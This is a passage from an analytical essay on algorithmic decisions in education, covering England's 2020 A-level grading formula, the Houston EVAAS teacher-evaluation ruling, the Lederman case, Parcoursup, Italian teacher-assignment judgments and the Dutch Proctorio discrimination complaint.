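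It is also common to trust algorithms too little. In experiments from 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes stopped relying on it even when it still outperformed the human alternative. A 2019 study found that laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. These findings are compatible, because people may start with high expectations and lose confidence when they see an error. The American parents behaved a little like this when they learned about the students who moved around. If people do lose confidence this way, opacity helps preserve trust by hiding errors.

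Algorithmic scores have usually swayed professionals in real institutions less than volunteers in experiments, though not always. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less as time went on. In a separate study, giving judges a risk assessment before they decided on pretrial release had little overall effect on their decisions.

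In one study, child welfare workers who screened hotline calls were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Workers reduced the gap to 9 percent by using their own judgment.

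The example closest to Ruth's adviser comes from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where researchers studied advisers who worked with an algorithm. They estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the algorithm didn't have. Advisers who talk to students can evidently add a good deal to a prediction.

Discretion can also make things worse. Kentucky gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score, and judges who overrode it were more likely to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Following the recommendation more often would have reduced the racial gap. Encouraging staff to use their own judgment helps only if it is better than the model's, so someone has to check their judgment as well.

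Several things probably made it easier for the admissions officers to resist the scores. They could form their own opinion of each applicant from the essays, recommendation letters and school background. The university presented the score as a rough signal and didn't use it as a cutoff. The officers were also experienced, and they had to build a whole class, which they couldn't do from a single number. The researchers didn't vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which ones mattered.

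Workload alone is probably not the explanation. The admissions officers were also under pressure, because applications had risen and test scores had become optional. The university had introduced the algorithmic scores partly to help them decide where to spend their time. But every applicant still got a human review, whereas an adviser with hundreds of students can't review everyone and may use the score to decide whose file to open.

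That gives the score much more influence, even over an adviser who is sceptical of it. Advisers at Centennial College saw a colour without a probability or a reason, and had little basis for questioning it. Ruth's adviser is in a similar position when he first sees her red marker. He can correct the mistake once he meets her, because she will tell him about the operation. But if the model had missed another student who was about to stop coming to school, he would have seen no marker and probably wouldn't have met the student to find out.

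## What happened when England graded students by formula in 2020?

English schools couldn't overrule the formula that determined most A-level grades in 2020, whereas American admissions officers could ignore a score they distrusted. Students in England usually take A levels in three or four subjects at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. The government abandoned the formula four days after students saw their results.

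### Cancelled exams and a fixed distribution

On 18 March 2020, with schools about to close because of the pandemic, the government cancelled that summer's A levels and GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. For *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, Ozga, Baird and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in what followed. They report that the exam regulator, Ofqual, would have preferred to delay the exams or hold at least some of them with social distancing. A government official told them there had been no pandemic plan and ministers and officials settled everything within 48 hours.

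On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instructed Ofqual to develop a statistical method of awarding grades. He wrote that it should ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Teachers tend to predict higher grades than their students achieve, so this instruction more or less guaranteed that many students would get lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

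For each student in each subject, schools gave the exam boards the grade that teachers thought the student would most likely have got in the exam, and the student's rank among classmates with the same predicted grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that people are better at comparing students with each other than with an abstract standard. In earlier research, teachers had predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low, but they put students in roughly the right order. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the predictions to students or parents, who might have put pressure on the teachers.

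By early June the schools had submitted more than five million grades and ranks. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is a natural way to think about one student, but every year some students have a bad day. If the exam boards had awarded the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries getting an A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent.

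### Choosing among eleven models

Ofqual rejected two approaches before it tested anything. The first was to adjust every school's grades by the same amount, which would have rewarded schools that predicted optimistically and punished cautious ones. The second was to predict each student's grade from their earlier results. Ofqual thought those results were too weak a guide to any individual's grade, and that using them to override the teachers' rankings might be "akin to profiling". It decided to predict the spread of grades at each school and use the teachers' rankings to decide who got which grade.

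Ofqual and the exam boards then compared eleven models of this kind. Three started from each school's past grades, five predicted marks from students' earlier results, and three predicted the probability of each grade. The researchers used each model to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data and checked how often a student's predicted grade matched the real one. The three models that started from schools' past grades were consistently among the most accurate. They were also easier for several exam boards to run for up to 157 qualifications at once. Ofqual chose the simplest of these three, partly because it would be easy to explain.

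The test had a serious weakness because it gave every model a perfect ranking of students, which none would have in 2020. Nobody had collected teachers' rankings in 2019, so the researchers ranked students by their actual exam marks. Ofqual acknowledges that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings. The test was a good way to compare the models, but it probably exaggerated how accurately any of them would grade a particular student.

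### The formula

Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), its binding instructions to the exam boards, gives the central equation:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pₖⱼ | The share of school j's students in a subject who should get grade k or better in 2020 |
| cₖⱼ | The share of the school's past students in that subject who got grade k or better, usually over three years for A levels |
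| qₖⱼ | The share of the 2020 students who would get grade k or better if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results |
| pₖⱼ | The same prediction for the school's past students |
| rⱼ | The share of students whose earlier results are available, among past or current students, whichever is lower |

The calculation starts with the school's past grades (c) and adjusts them by comparing the GCSE results of this year's students with those of past students. To find p and q, the exam boards divided students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE score and calculated how many in each band had gone on to get each A-level grade. If this year's students have better GCSEs than their predecessors, q is larger than p and the school's predicted grades rise. The adjustment shrinks if many students have no GCSE record. If none have one, r is zero and the school gets the same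 grade distribution as before.

In Ofqual's example, 42.7 percent of a school's past students got a B or better. The shares predicted from national patterns were 38.3 percent for those students and 43.7 percent for the new ones. With r at 0.89, the new share is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 percent. The school has 35 students in the subject, so the 17 ranked highest get a B or better. The student ranked last fails, largely because four of the school's 89 past students failed.

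### A class of twenty

Suppose Amira is ranked fourth in a chemistry class of 20. After the adjustment, the grade distribution for her class is 15 percent A*, 20 percent A, 35 percent B and 30 percent C. The top three students get an A*, the next four, including Amira, get an A, the next seven a B and the last six a C.

Amira therefore gets an A, however good her own work is. Five students in the class might have earned an A* in the exam, but the formula can't reflect this unless their GCSE results were also unusually good. Her teachers may have predicted an A* for her, but in a class this size their predictions affect only the order of the students. If they had ranked her third, another student would have lost an A*.

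These grades were provisional, because the exam boards still had to make the national results come out right. To do so, they gave every student an artificial mark on a scale with 100 marks per grade, where an A started at 500 and an A* at 600:

X = 100 × [k + (Pₖ − (ρ − 0.5)/n) / (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁)]

Here k is the provisional grade as a number (5 for an A, 6 for an A*), ρ is the student's rank and n is the size of the class. Pₖ is the share of the class that should get that grade or better, and Pₖ₊₁ is the share that should get the next grade up or better. For Amira, the mark is 100 × [5 + (0.35 − 0.175)/(0.35 − 0.15)], or 587.5. This looks precise to half a point, although no examiner had read any of her work. The exam boards then moved the boundaries so that each subject's national results matched a prediction as closely as possible. Amira would get an A* only if they lowered the A* boundary to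 587.5 or below.

### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by an average (the harmonic mean) of the number of students in 2020 and the total number in the past years:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₂₀₂₀ + 0.5/n_past)

If H was below 5, students got the grades their teachers had predicted. If it was above 15, the formula alone set the distribution of grades. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − H)/10. If a school had taught six students a year in a subject, H would be 9 and the teachers' grades would count for 60 percent. If it had taught ten a year, H would be 15 and the teachers' grades would not count.

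Teachers' grades were usually generous, so a student in a small class was likely to do better than an equally good student in a large one. Private schools tend to have smaller classes and are more likely to teach subjects such as Latin, so the exception for small classes could favour their students even though it applied to every type of school.

| A-level subject | Schools where students simply got their teachers' grades | Share of students getting A or better, compared with the national prediction |
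|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | +19.7 points |
| German | 70% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 69% | +17.5 points |
| Economics | 13% | +0.7 points |
| Mathematics | 9% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | +0.5 points |

Ofqual had expected something like this, but on a smaller scale. In a simulation that assumed teachers would overrate 30 percent of their students, the share getting an A or better in Latin rose by only 4.4 points. Ofqual had also considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to students in large classes.

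That was a reasonable decision, and it probably helped students at some small state schools too. But it left students in large classes at a disadvantage relative to students in small classes, who were competing for the same university places. Ofqual admitted that it couldn't measure or control for this.

### What outsiders knew before results day

Ofqual made some of its plans public. It held a consultation that received over 12,500 responses, and in May it announced how many years of past results it would use. By July, the public knew that the model would draw on schools' past results, students' earlier attainment and the expected national distribution, but not how the model would combine them.

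This made it hard for outside experts to help. The Royal Statistical Society told Parliament's Education Committee that neither it nor other external experts could comment on whether the methods were robust. It had offered to help Ofqual but withdrew when Ofqual asked it to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ozga and colleagues reply that such agreements are now standard practice and that Ofqual's advisory group had plenty of relevant expertise. One of them, Jo-Anne Baird, was in that group, so she knows its expertise firsthand but isn't a neutral judge of it.

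The Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual promised details in the coming weeks, and on 27 July it told head teachers that it would publish them on results day. In an earlier version of Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), the section on the formula is blank except for the words "Embargoed until 20 August 2020". GCSE results were due that day, a week after A-level results.

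*Model students* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) argued on 28 July that Ofqual had a legal duty to disclose the model. Its main precedent was a case brought by the drug company Eisai against NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to use. NICE had relied on a model of how cost-effective Eisai's drugs were but refused to give the company a version it could run. The Court of Appeal held that the refusal made the consultation unfair, because Eisai couldn't properly test the model's reliability.

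From this and later cases, Maxwell and Tomlinson derived a presumption of disclosure. When a model plays an important part in a government decision that might affect people's rights or interests, the government must disclose enough for people to understand the decision, comment on it meaningfully and challenge it in court. They thought Ofqual clearly met the conditions because it had chosen to consult the public, its decisions would affect thousands of students' prospects, and the model might directly determine their grades.

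This was a prediction about how courts would extend the earlier cases, but it seems a strong one. Maxwell and Tomlinson anticipated the objections that disclosure would let teachers game the system or would take too much time and money, and noted that judges had been slow to accept such administrative excuses. The worry about gaming was especially weak by late July, because schools had submitted their grades and rankings weeks earlier. Even in May, a teacher who knew the formula couldn't have used it to raise the grades of a large class as a whole, though she could have gained by predicting generously for a small one. After June, the main risk of disclosure was that schools would work out the results early.

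Maxwell and Tomlinson also warned that high achievers at historically low-performing schools might get lower grades than they deserved. They saw this risk from Ofqual's general description, without the equation. With the full method, statisticians could have estimated how many students were at risk while there was still time to change the formula.

### Results day and the reversal

A-level students received their grades on 13 August.

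| Share of A-level entries in England | A* | A or better | B or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |

The calculated grades were slightly better than the previous year's results, mostly because of the small classes. But students compared them with their teachers' predictions. According to Ofqual, about 2 percent of grades were higher than the teachers' grade and 39 percent, or some 281,000, were lower. About 25,000 of those were lower by two grades or more. Ozga and colleagues put the share of lowered grades at nearly 36 percent, but that figure covers only those that fell by exactly one grade.

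The grades caused an immediate public outcry. Journalists reported on students whose results were far below their predicted grades, and on high achievers who seemed to have suffered for attending low-performing schools, often in poorer areas. Parents whose children had lost their preferred university place complained to their members of Parliament.

Williamson had tried to prevent this the day before by announcing a "triple lock". Students could choose between the calculated grade, a valid mock exam grade and a real exam in the autumn. But schools had held mock exams under very different conditions, and some hadn't held them at all, so it was hard to say which grades should count.

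Ofqual published its technical report on results day, as promised. The report explains the method in detail over more than 300 pages, but Amira could not have reproduced her grade from it alone. She would also have needed her school's past chemistry results, her classmates' GCSE scores, her rank and the final national boundaries. Ofqual's worked example would also have been hard to follow, because it gives the school's past share of A grades or better as 19.1 percent in one step and 19.7 percent in a later one.

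Understanding the calculation wouldn't have got Amira the A* either. Students couldn't use appeals to dispute their teachers' rankings. Appeals mainly covered wrong data and mistakes in applying the procedure, so if the exam board had put the right numbers into the formula, she had no mistake to appeal against. In a normal year, she could have asked for a review of the marking, but in 2020 there was no exam paper to review. Ofqual expected appeals to change fewer grades than reviews and appeals usually do. She could have taken the autumn exam, but that would have been too late for a university place that September.

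On 17 August the government abandoned the formula, three days before GCSE students were due to get their results, so they never had to rely on it. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student received the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Almost 38 percent of A-level grades were now an A or better, up from 25 percent in 2019. Ofqual also withdrew its earlier guidance on awarding and appeals, according to its *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020).

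Ofqual released computer code for the formula in December. Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published* notes that the code showed how exam boards could meet the requirements, and that each board decided on its own final version. So four months after the formula stopped mattering, the public still didn't have the exact code used to produce the grades.

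### How accurate and fair were the calculated grades?

Ofqual had a better defence than the outcry suggested. In the test on 2019 data, which left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Exam marking isn't perfectly reliable either. Ofqual compared how often the formula predicted the exact grade with how often ordinary examiners' marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's, and the ranges were similar.

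The comparison overstates the formula's accuracy, because the test used perfect rankings. A grade that is off by only one also doesn't help a student who needs an A for her university place and gets a B.

Ofqual also looked for bias. Before choosing the model, it checked whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more students from particular groups, defined by characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, special educational needs and family poverty. After calculating the 2020 grades, it analysed individual students' results. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) reports "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias".

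This finding deserves some weight, but its scope is narrow. Ofqual aimed to avoid widening or narrowing the existing gaps between groups in exam results. If poorer students did worse by the same amount in 2020 as in 2019, the formula would pass. That standard is defensible for a regulator asked to replace an exam, since the exam wouldn't have removed those gaps either.

Group averages can also hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose two equally low-income students attend different schools, one where no student has ever got an A* and one where several do every year. The first student deserves an A* but gets an A, while the second deserves an A but gets an A*. These errors cancel out, so the average grade for low-income students is correct even though both students got the wrong grade.

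The teachers' grades were also unfair. Some schools had predicted cautiously, perhaps after studying their past results as Ofqual had encouraged, and others had been optimistic. After the reversal, two equally good students could get different grades because one had a more generous teacher, which Ofqual had designed the formula to prevent.

### Why did the formula lose its legitimacy?

Technical error was probably the least important cause. As far as the evidence shows, the exam boards applied the formula as Ofqual designed it. Most of the outlying results journalists found were to be expected from a method that predicts well for groups and badly for unusual individuals.

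Secrecy did more harm, chiefly because it delayed the debate. Ofqual heard the strongest objections after students had already lost university places, when it could no longer fix the formula quietly. But more openness alone wouldn't have saved the formula. Publishing the method on results day didn't calm the public, and the teachers' grades that replaced the calculated ones were in some ways more opaque, because nobody published how each school had arrived at them. The public accepted them anyway, although this doesn't prove that people thought the process was fair. No student's grade fell in the reversal and many rose, and Esch and colleagues found that students who are happy with a result tend to approve of the process.

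The deepest problem was the principle of grading students by their school's past results. Exam boards had used statistics for years to keep national results stable, but Ozga and colleagues point out that applying them at the level of each school was new in 2020. In a normal year, a student at a school that has never had an A* can still get one by writing excellent answers, but in 2020 she had no exam in which to prove the prediction wrong. Amira's grade depended on the results of students who had left before she took the course, and it's hard to see how anyone could give her that as a reason why her chemistry deserved an A.

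Disappointment is a simpler explanation for the outcry. Williamson's instruction meant that almost any method would have lowered hundreds of thousands of grades, and a uniform cut might have made people just as angry. Disappointment may well explain why the formula lost its perceived legitimacy so quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the formula deserved to be accepted (its normative legitimacy). That depends most on the principle of limiting students' grades because of how others at their school had done, which a fully public and perfectly calculated version would still have followed.

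The case also counts against the idea that statistical objectivity reliably protects a contested decision. Hirschman and Bosk suggested that numbers give the most protection when they come from prediction, but Ofqual's formula was a prediction and lost its political support within days. Students could compare the result with a teacher's judgment, an advantage that many automated decisions don't offer. Hundreds of thousands of them also got their results on the same morning. Ruth has no second opinion to compare with her red marker, and she doesn't know who else has been given a red marker.

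The International Baccalaureate (IB) offers a rough comparison. It kept the details of its 2020 grading algorithm secret, while Ofqual published its formula on results day, yet students protested in both cases. This suggests that disclosure at that stage made little difference to whether students accepted their grades, but it did affect what they could argue about. A-level students and their parents could attack a specific rule about schools' past results and complain to the politicians who had ordered stable grades. IB students were spread around the world and had no single government to complain to.

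## What have courts and tribunals required when such systems were challenged?

England dropped its grading formula within days because of public anger, before any court had ruled on it. Elsewhere, teachers and students went to court or to an equality body. Their cases depended less on whether a system was accurate than on whether the people it affected could learn enough about it to challenge it.

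### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers partly by a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher had raised or lowered students' progress on standardised tests. The scores came from EVAAS, software the district licensed from the company SAS. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described how EVAAS rated teachers. EVAAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance. The result put the teacher in one of five categories, ranging from "well above" average growth (2 or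 more) to "well below" (less than −2).

This invented example is simpler than the real model. Suppose students across the state gain 10 points on average and Ms Ortiz's students gain 7.02, a difference of −2.98. If the standard error is 1.5, dividing the difference by it gives −1.99, and her rating is "below".

Suppose a clerk enters the wrong scores for a class in another school, making its average gain 30 points too high. The state average rises to 10.03 if it covers 1,000 classes of equal size. Ms Ortiz's students' scores have not changed, but her difference is now −3.01 and her result is −2.01, so her rating falls to "well below". The teachers' expert, Jesse Rothstein, testified that there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

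The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's report. So it did not promptly correct a score even when it knew of a mistake, although most errors would change other teachers' scores too little to matter. The court called the scores' dependence on one another "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

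### What the Houston court decided

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of removing at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed only 20 to 25 percent of them a year.

The union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking property without due process. A teacher's contract can count as property. Due process includes telling her why she is losing her job in enough detail for her to point out a mistake. Houston's teachers couldn't point out mistakes in their scores, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. Rothstein saw much more of the code than any teacher could but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

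The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and had questioned its director. But they couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers were in a similar position, because a general description of EVAAS didn't help a teacher check whether SAS had calculated her score correctly.

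The district also argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer would consider in a dismissal. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Admissions officers at the American university in the earlier experiment seem to have had more freedom, but their employer hadn't set a target for rejecting applicants with low scores.

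Smith was ruling only on the district's request to dismiss the case before trial. He let the due process claim about secrecy proceed but dismissed all the others, including a claim that the policy was too vague for teachers to follow. He didn't decide that any teacher's score was wrong or that EVAAS was a bad measure. Rothstein had agreed that there was fairly good evidence linking the scores to teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

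The judge also did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if a secret algorithm can't meet due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret alone. This is a good answer to the trade-secrecy defence, because SAS could keep its code secret but Houston couldn't then use the results to dismiss people.

The two sides settled in October 2017, so the claim never went to trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 but had told the court it might use EVAAS again.

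Houston teachers went to court again in 2023, over a new evaluation system. This time they accused the district of breaking state law by designing the system without consulting them, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the works for state's teacher evaluation system*. That complaint would apply even to a fully transparent system. A judge temporarily suspended the system (Community Impact, *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system*, 2023).

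### A score of 1 out of 20

Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island, challenged her score more directly. New York used a growth model that, like Houston's, compared students' progress with that of others. In one year her score fell from 14 out of 20 to 1, and her rating fell from "effective" to "ineffective", although in both years about two-thirds of her students met the state's standards, roughly twice the state average. She could not appeal within the education department, so she sued.

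The state replied that the teacher was confusing achievement with growth. A class can stay far above average and still improve less than expected, and 26 of her 32 students had done worse than similar students. The state's lawyer said her students' growth was below that of 98 percent of similar students, according to NYSSBA's *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues* (2015).

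This was a reasonable reply, but the model measured growth poorly among students already near the top. One such student had scored 394 in third-grade maths, and the model predicted 399 for the next year. The student got 64 questions right and two wrong, for a score of 377. Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that student.

In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), the Supreme Court for Albany County, a trial court despite its name, found Lederman's rating "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it lacked a sound basis in reason or the facts. The judge, Roger McDonough, cited evidence that such models are biased against teachers whose students do very well or very badly, as well as her small class and the state's failure to explain the sudden drop in her score. He was most troubled that the state had fixed the share of teachers in each category beforehand. It would have rated 7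 percent of them ineffective even if every student in New York had improved.

McDonough set aside Lederman's score of 1 but declined to rule on the growth model itself. By then the state had suspended the model's use in employment decisions until 2019, promised a new model and created a way for teachers to appeal. McDonough also refused to unseal confidential data from the case. Lederman's score had returned to the effective range the year after she received the 1, which suggests that the low score was largely due to chance.

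Smith had rejected a similar argument in Houston, largely because he applied a more lenient test. He asked whether a government could rationally believe that the scores would help it employ good teachers, while McDonough asked whether one teacher's score had a sound basis. It is very hard for a teacher to win under Smith's test. In an earlier Tennessee case, a judge gave examples of a truly irrational measure, including whether the Nashville baseball team had had a winning season.

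A challenge like Lederman's is also difficult to bring. She had statements from seven experts, her principal, her superintendent, parents and former students. An individual has much less to prove under the Houston teachers' argument about secrecy, because she has to show only that she has no way to check her score, not that it is wrong.

### France's university admissions platform

French students apply to public undergraduate programmes through Parcoursup, a national platform that opened in 2018. The government published the algorithm that turns the programmes' rankings of applicants into offers. But each programme produced its own ranking, sometimes with its own formula, which it didn't have to publish. Applicants therefore couldn't learn from the national code why a particular programme had ranked them where it did.

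French law normally requires public bodies to disclose the rules of algorithms they use to make decisions about people. The 2018 law exempted these local formulas. Only a rejected applicant could ask for the criteria and the reasons for her result, and only after the decision. The students' union UNEF requested the local algorithms and source code from the University of La Réunion. The Conseil d'État (2020), France's highest administrative court, records that the university never answered, which counted as a refusal.

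The dispute reached the Constitutional Council, which decides whether laws are constitutional. In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, the Council upheld the exemption on one condition. It accepted that secrecy protects the independence of the staff who judge applications. It also noted that applicants could read the general criteria beforehand and get reasons afterwards, and that the law required people to assess each application as well. It didn't examine how thoroughly they did so, although a committee might approve a spreadsheet's ranking with few changes.

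The Council held that after each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used and say how far it used algorithms. It based this requirement on the Declaration of 1789, which gives society the right to ask public officials to account for their work. Because that right belongs to everyone, disclosure to rejected applicants wasn't enough.

Both sides claimed victory. In *Parcoursup* (2020), UNEF announced the end of opacity and said the algorithms would have to be made public. In *La décision du Conseil constitutionnel stabilise juridiquement Parcoursup* (2020), the universities' presidents welcomed the ruling for putting the platform on a firmer legal footing. The presidents were closer to the truth, because the Council had required disclosure of the criteria and a statement about algorithms, but not formulas or code. It had also rejected UNEF's argument that applicants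 couldn't appeal effectively without them.

A university could comply by reporting only that it considered marks and motivation letters and used software for a first ranking. The public wouldn't know whether half a point in maths outweighed an excellent letter. A rejected applicant could learn more, because the Council expected institutions to tell her on request how they had weighted their general criteria.

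The French government later told the Assemblée nationale that it would give programmes guidance and training on writing these public reports. That shows an intention to comply, but there is little evidence of how informative the reports were, so it is too early to say that the ruling ended the opacity of local rankings.

### Italian teachers sent far from home

Italy's courts required more. Under a mass hiring plan in 2015, the education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts. It sent a group of upper secondary teachers in Puglia to lower secondary schools in distant provinces. A few weeks later, teachers ranked below them got posts close to home. The ministry gave no reasons, and nobody knew how the algorithm worked.

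The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment no. 2270 of April 2019. It wrote that public bodies should be encouraged to use software to sort large numbers of applications by fixed rules, since software is faster and keeps out an official's negligence or malice. But it also said that an algorithm is still an administrative rule written by people, and that its mathematical form doesn't exempt it from the usual duties.

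The algorithm therefore had to be "knowable". The ministry had to be able to explain who had written it, how they had developed it, what it prioritized and which data it used. The ministry also had to translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could understand. Publishing code wouldn't satisfy this last requirement, which addresses what Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Judges also had to be able to review everything from the data entry to the reasonableness of the rule.

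In August 2017 the court ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts for the teachers, without relying on the software. The ministry found some, which gave the teachers what they wanted, and the court took this as indirect confirmation that the original assignments had been wrong. Those assignments also appeared to conflict with the law, which required the ministry to go through provinces in each teacher's order of preference.

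A second case, about transfers in 2016, went further. In judgment no. 8472 of December 2019, the court observed that algorithmic decisions take on an "aura of neutrality" because they seem to result from sterile calculation, even though people make value-laden choices about data and criteria. Critics give a similar account of statistical objectivity. The ministry argued that its algorithm only translated its instructions into mathematics. The court replied that the ministry had assumed this and needed to prove it.

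In this case, the court invalidated the procedure solely because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the posts. It didn't require proof that particular assignments broke the law. The court also rejected the software companies' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Smith's solution in Houston had been more favorable to the vendor, but either ruling would leave a public body in much the same position, unable to rely on a result that it can't explain or let anyone check.

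### Exam software and the burden of proof

Opacity creates a different problem in discrimination cases, because a person alleging discrimination normally has to produce some evidence of it first. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, sat remote exams in 2020–21 using Proctorio, a program that uses a webcam to check that a student is present. It repeatedly displayed "face not found" or "room too dark" and sometimes made her log in again mid-exam. She ended up working with a lamp shining in her face. The university denied that the software had discriminated.

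Pocornie took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issued an interim ruling in December 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) describes the reasoning. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so under European case law she could rely on more general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to work worse on darker skin, and both sides agreed that she had had some trouble. Together, these facts created a presumption of discrimination, which the university then had to disprove.

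The Institute found the university's evidence so far insufficient. The vendor cited an outside study that nobody else could read, and this secrecy hurt the university's case at this stage. The university's login data also didn't properly compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

But the university won on the main question in October 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), the Institute accepted that Pocornie hadn't had more problems than other students. It attributed her problems to things like a poor internet connection and her glasses, not her skin colour. It added that Proctorio might still discriminate in other situations.

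Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that the Institute also excused the university for not testing the software beforehand, because it had acted under pandemic pressure and trusted the vendor. However, the university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, a delay the Institute attributed to racial discrimination. In its own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam mentions only insufficient care. It apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and reconsider remote exams. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) explains that the Institute's rulings aren't binding, so it couldn't have ordered any of this.

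The digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticised the outcome in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). It objected that one of the university's own professors had written the university's statistical evidence, and that the Institute had looked at Pocornie's case in isolation. The first objection is a reason to check the analysis but doesn't show that it was wrong. The second points to a serious difficulty with individual cases. If a program locks out 4 percent of white students and 8 percent of Black students, half of the lockouts among Black students would probably have happened anyway, and a student can't easily show that hers wasn't one of them.

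Evidence about a whole group can avoid this difficulty. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) discusses how DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, checked students for misuse of grants. It describes the process as indirect discrimination because an apparently neutral practice disproportionately disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. European law allows such a practice if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

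In April 2026, Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reported that the Institute still found discrimination by algorithms hard to pinpoint and had asked a researcher, Hilde Weerts, how useful statistical tests of fairness are. Shifting the burden of proof helps only people who suspect discrimination. Pocornie saw an error message, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns that a person may never learn that an opaque system has discriminated against her.

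### Code, criteria, reasons or a new decision

None of these rulings ordered anyone to hand over source code, which people often demand first. In Houston, the code alone wouldn't have been enough to check a score, because that also required other students' test results, which a school can't simply give to every teacher. An independent expert could examine both the code and the results in confidence. Pocornie would probably have learned more from running Proctorio on many different faces than from reading its code.

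Published criteria, the French remedy, are better for exposing a bad rule. English students could object to the rule about their schools' past results without seeing the code. But published criteria won't show that a clerk typed in the wrong mark. To find that error, a student needs the facts and reasons behind her own result. She gets those reasons only after the decision, and, as in Daniel's case, they may explain the result without justifying it.

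A new decision is the most valuable remedy for the person who gets one. The Italian teachers wanted posts near home, which an explanation would not have given them. A new decision was unusually easy to provide in their case because suitable posts existed and the law already set the rules for allocating them. A university that has filled all its places can't admit a wrongly rejected applicant without adding a place or taking one from somebody else. A new decision also leaves the system in use for everyone else unless a court overturns the procedure, as the Italian court did.

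Most of the systems in these cases followed rules or statistical methods that somebody could in principle have explained. The Italian standard would be much harder to meet for a language model, which has no compact formula that the ministry could translate into a legal rule. The Council of State allowed for algorithms in decisions that involve discretion, but required that a person be able to check and overrule the result. If a school can't explain why a language model gave an essay a low mark, it could still ask a teacher to mark the essay again without seeing the model's mark.

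## What must schools and colleges disclose under current law?

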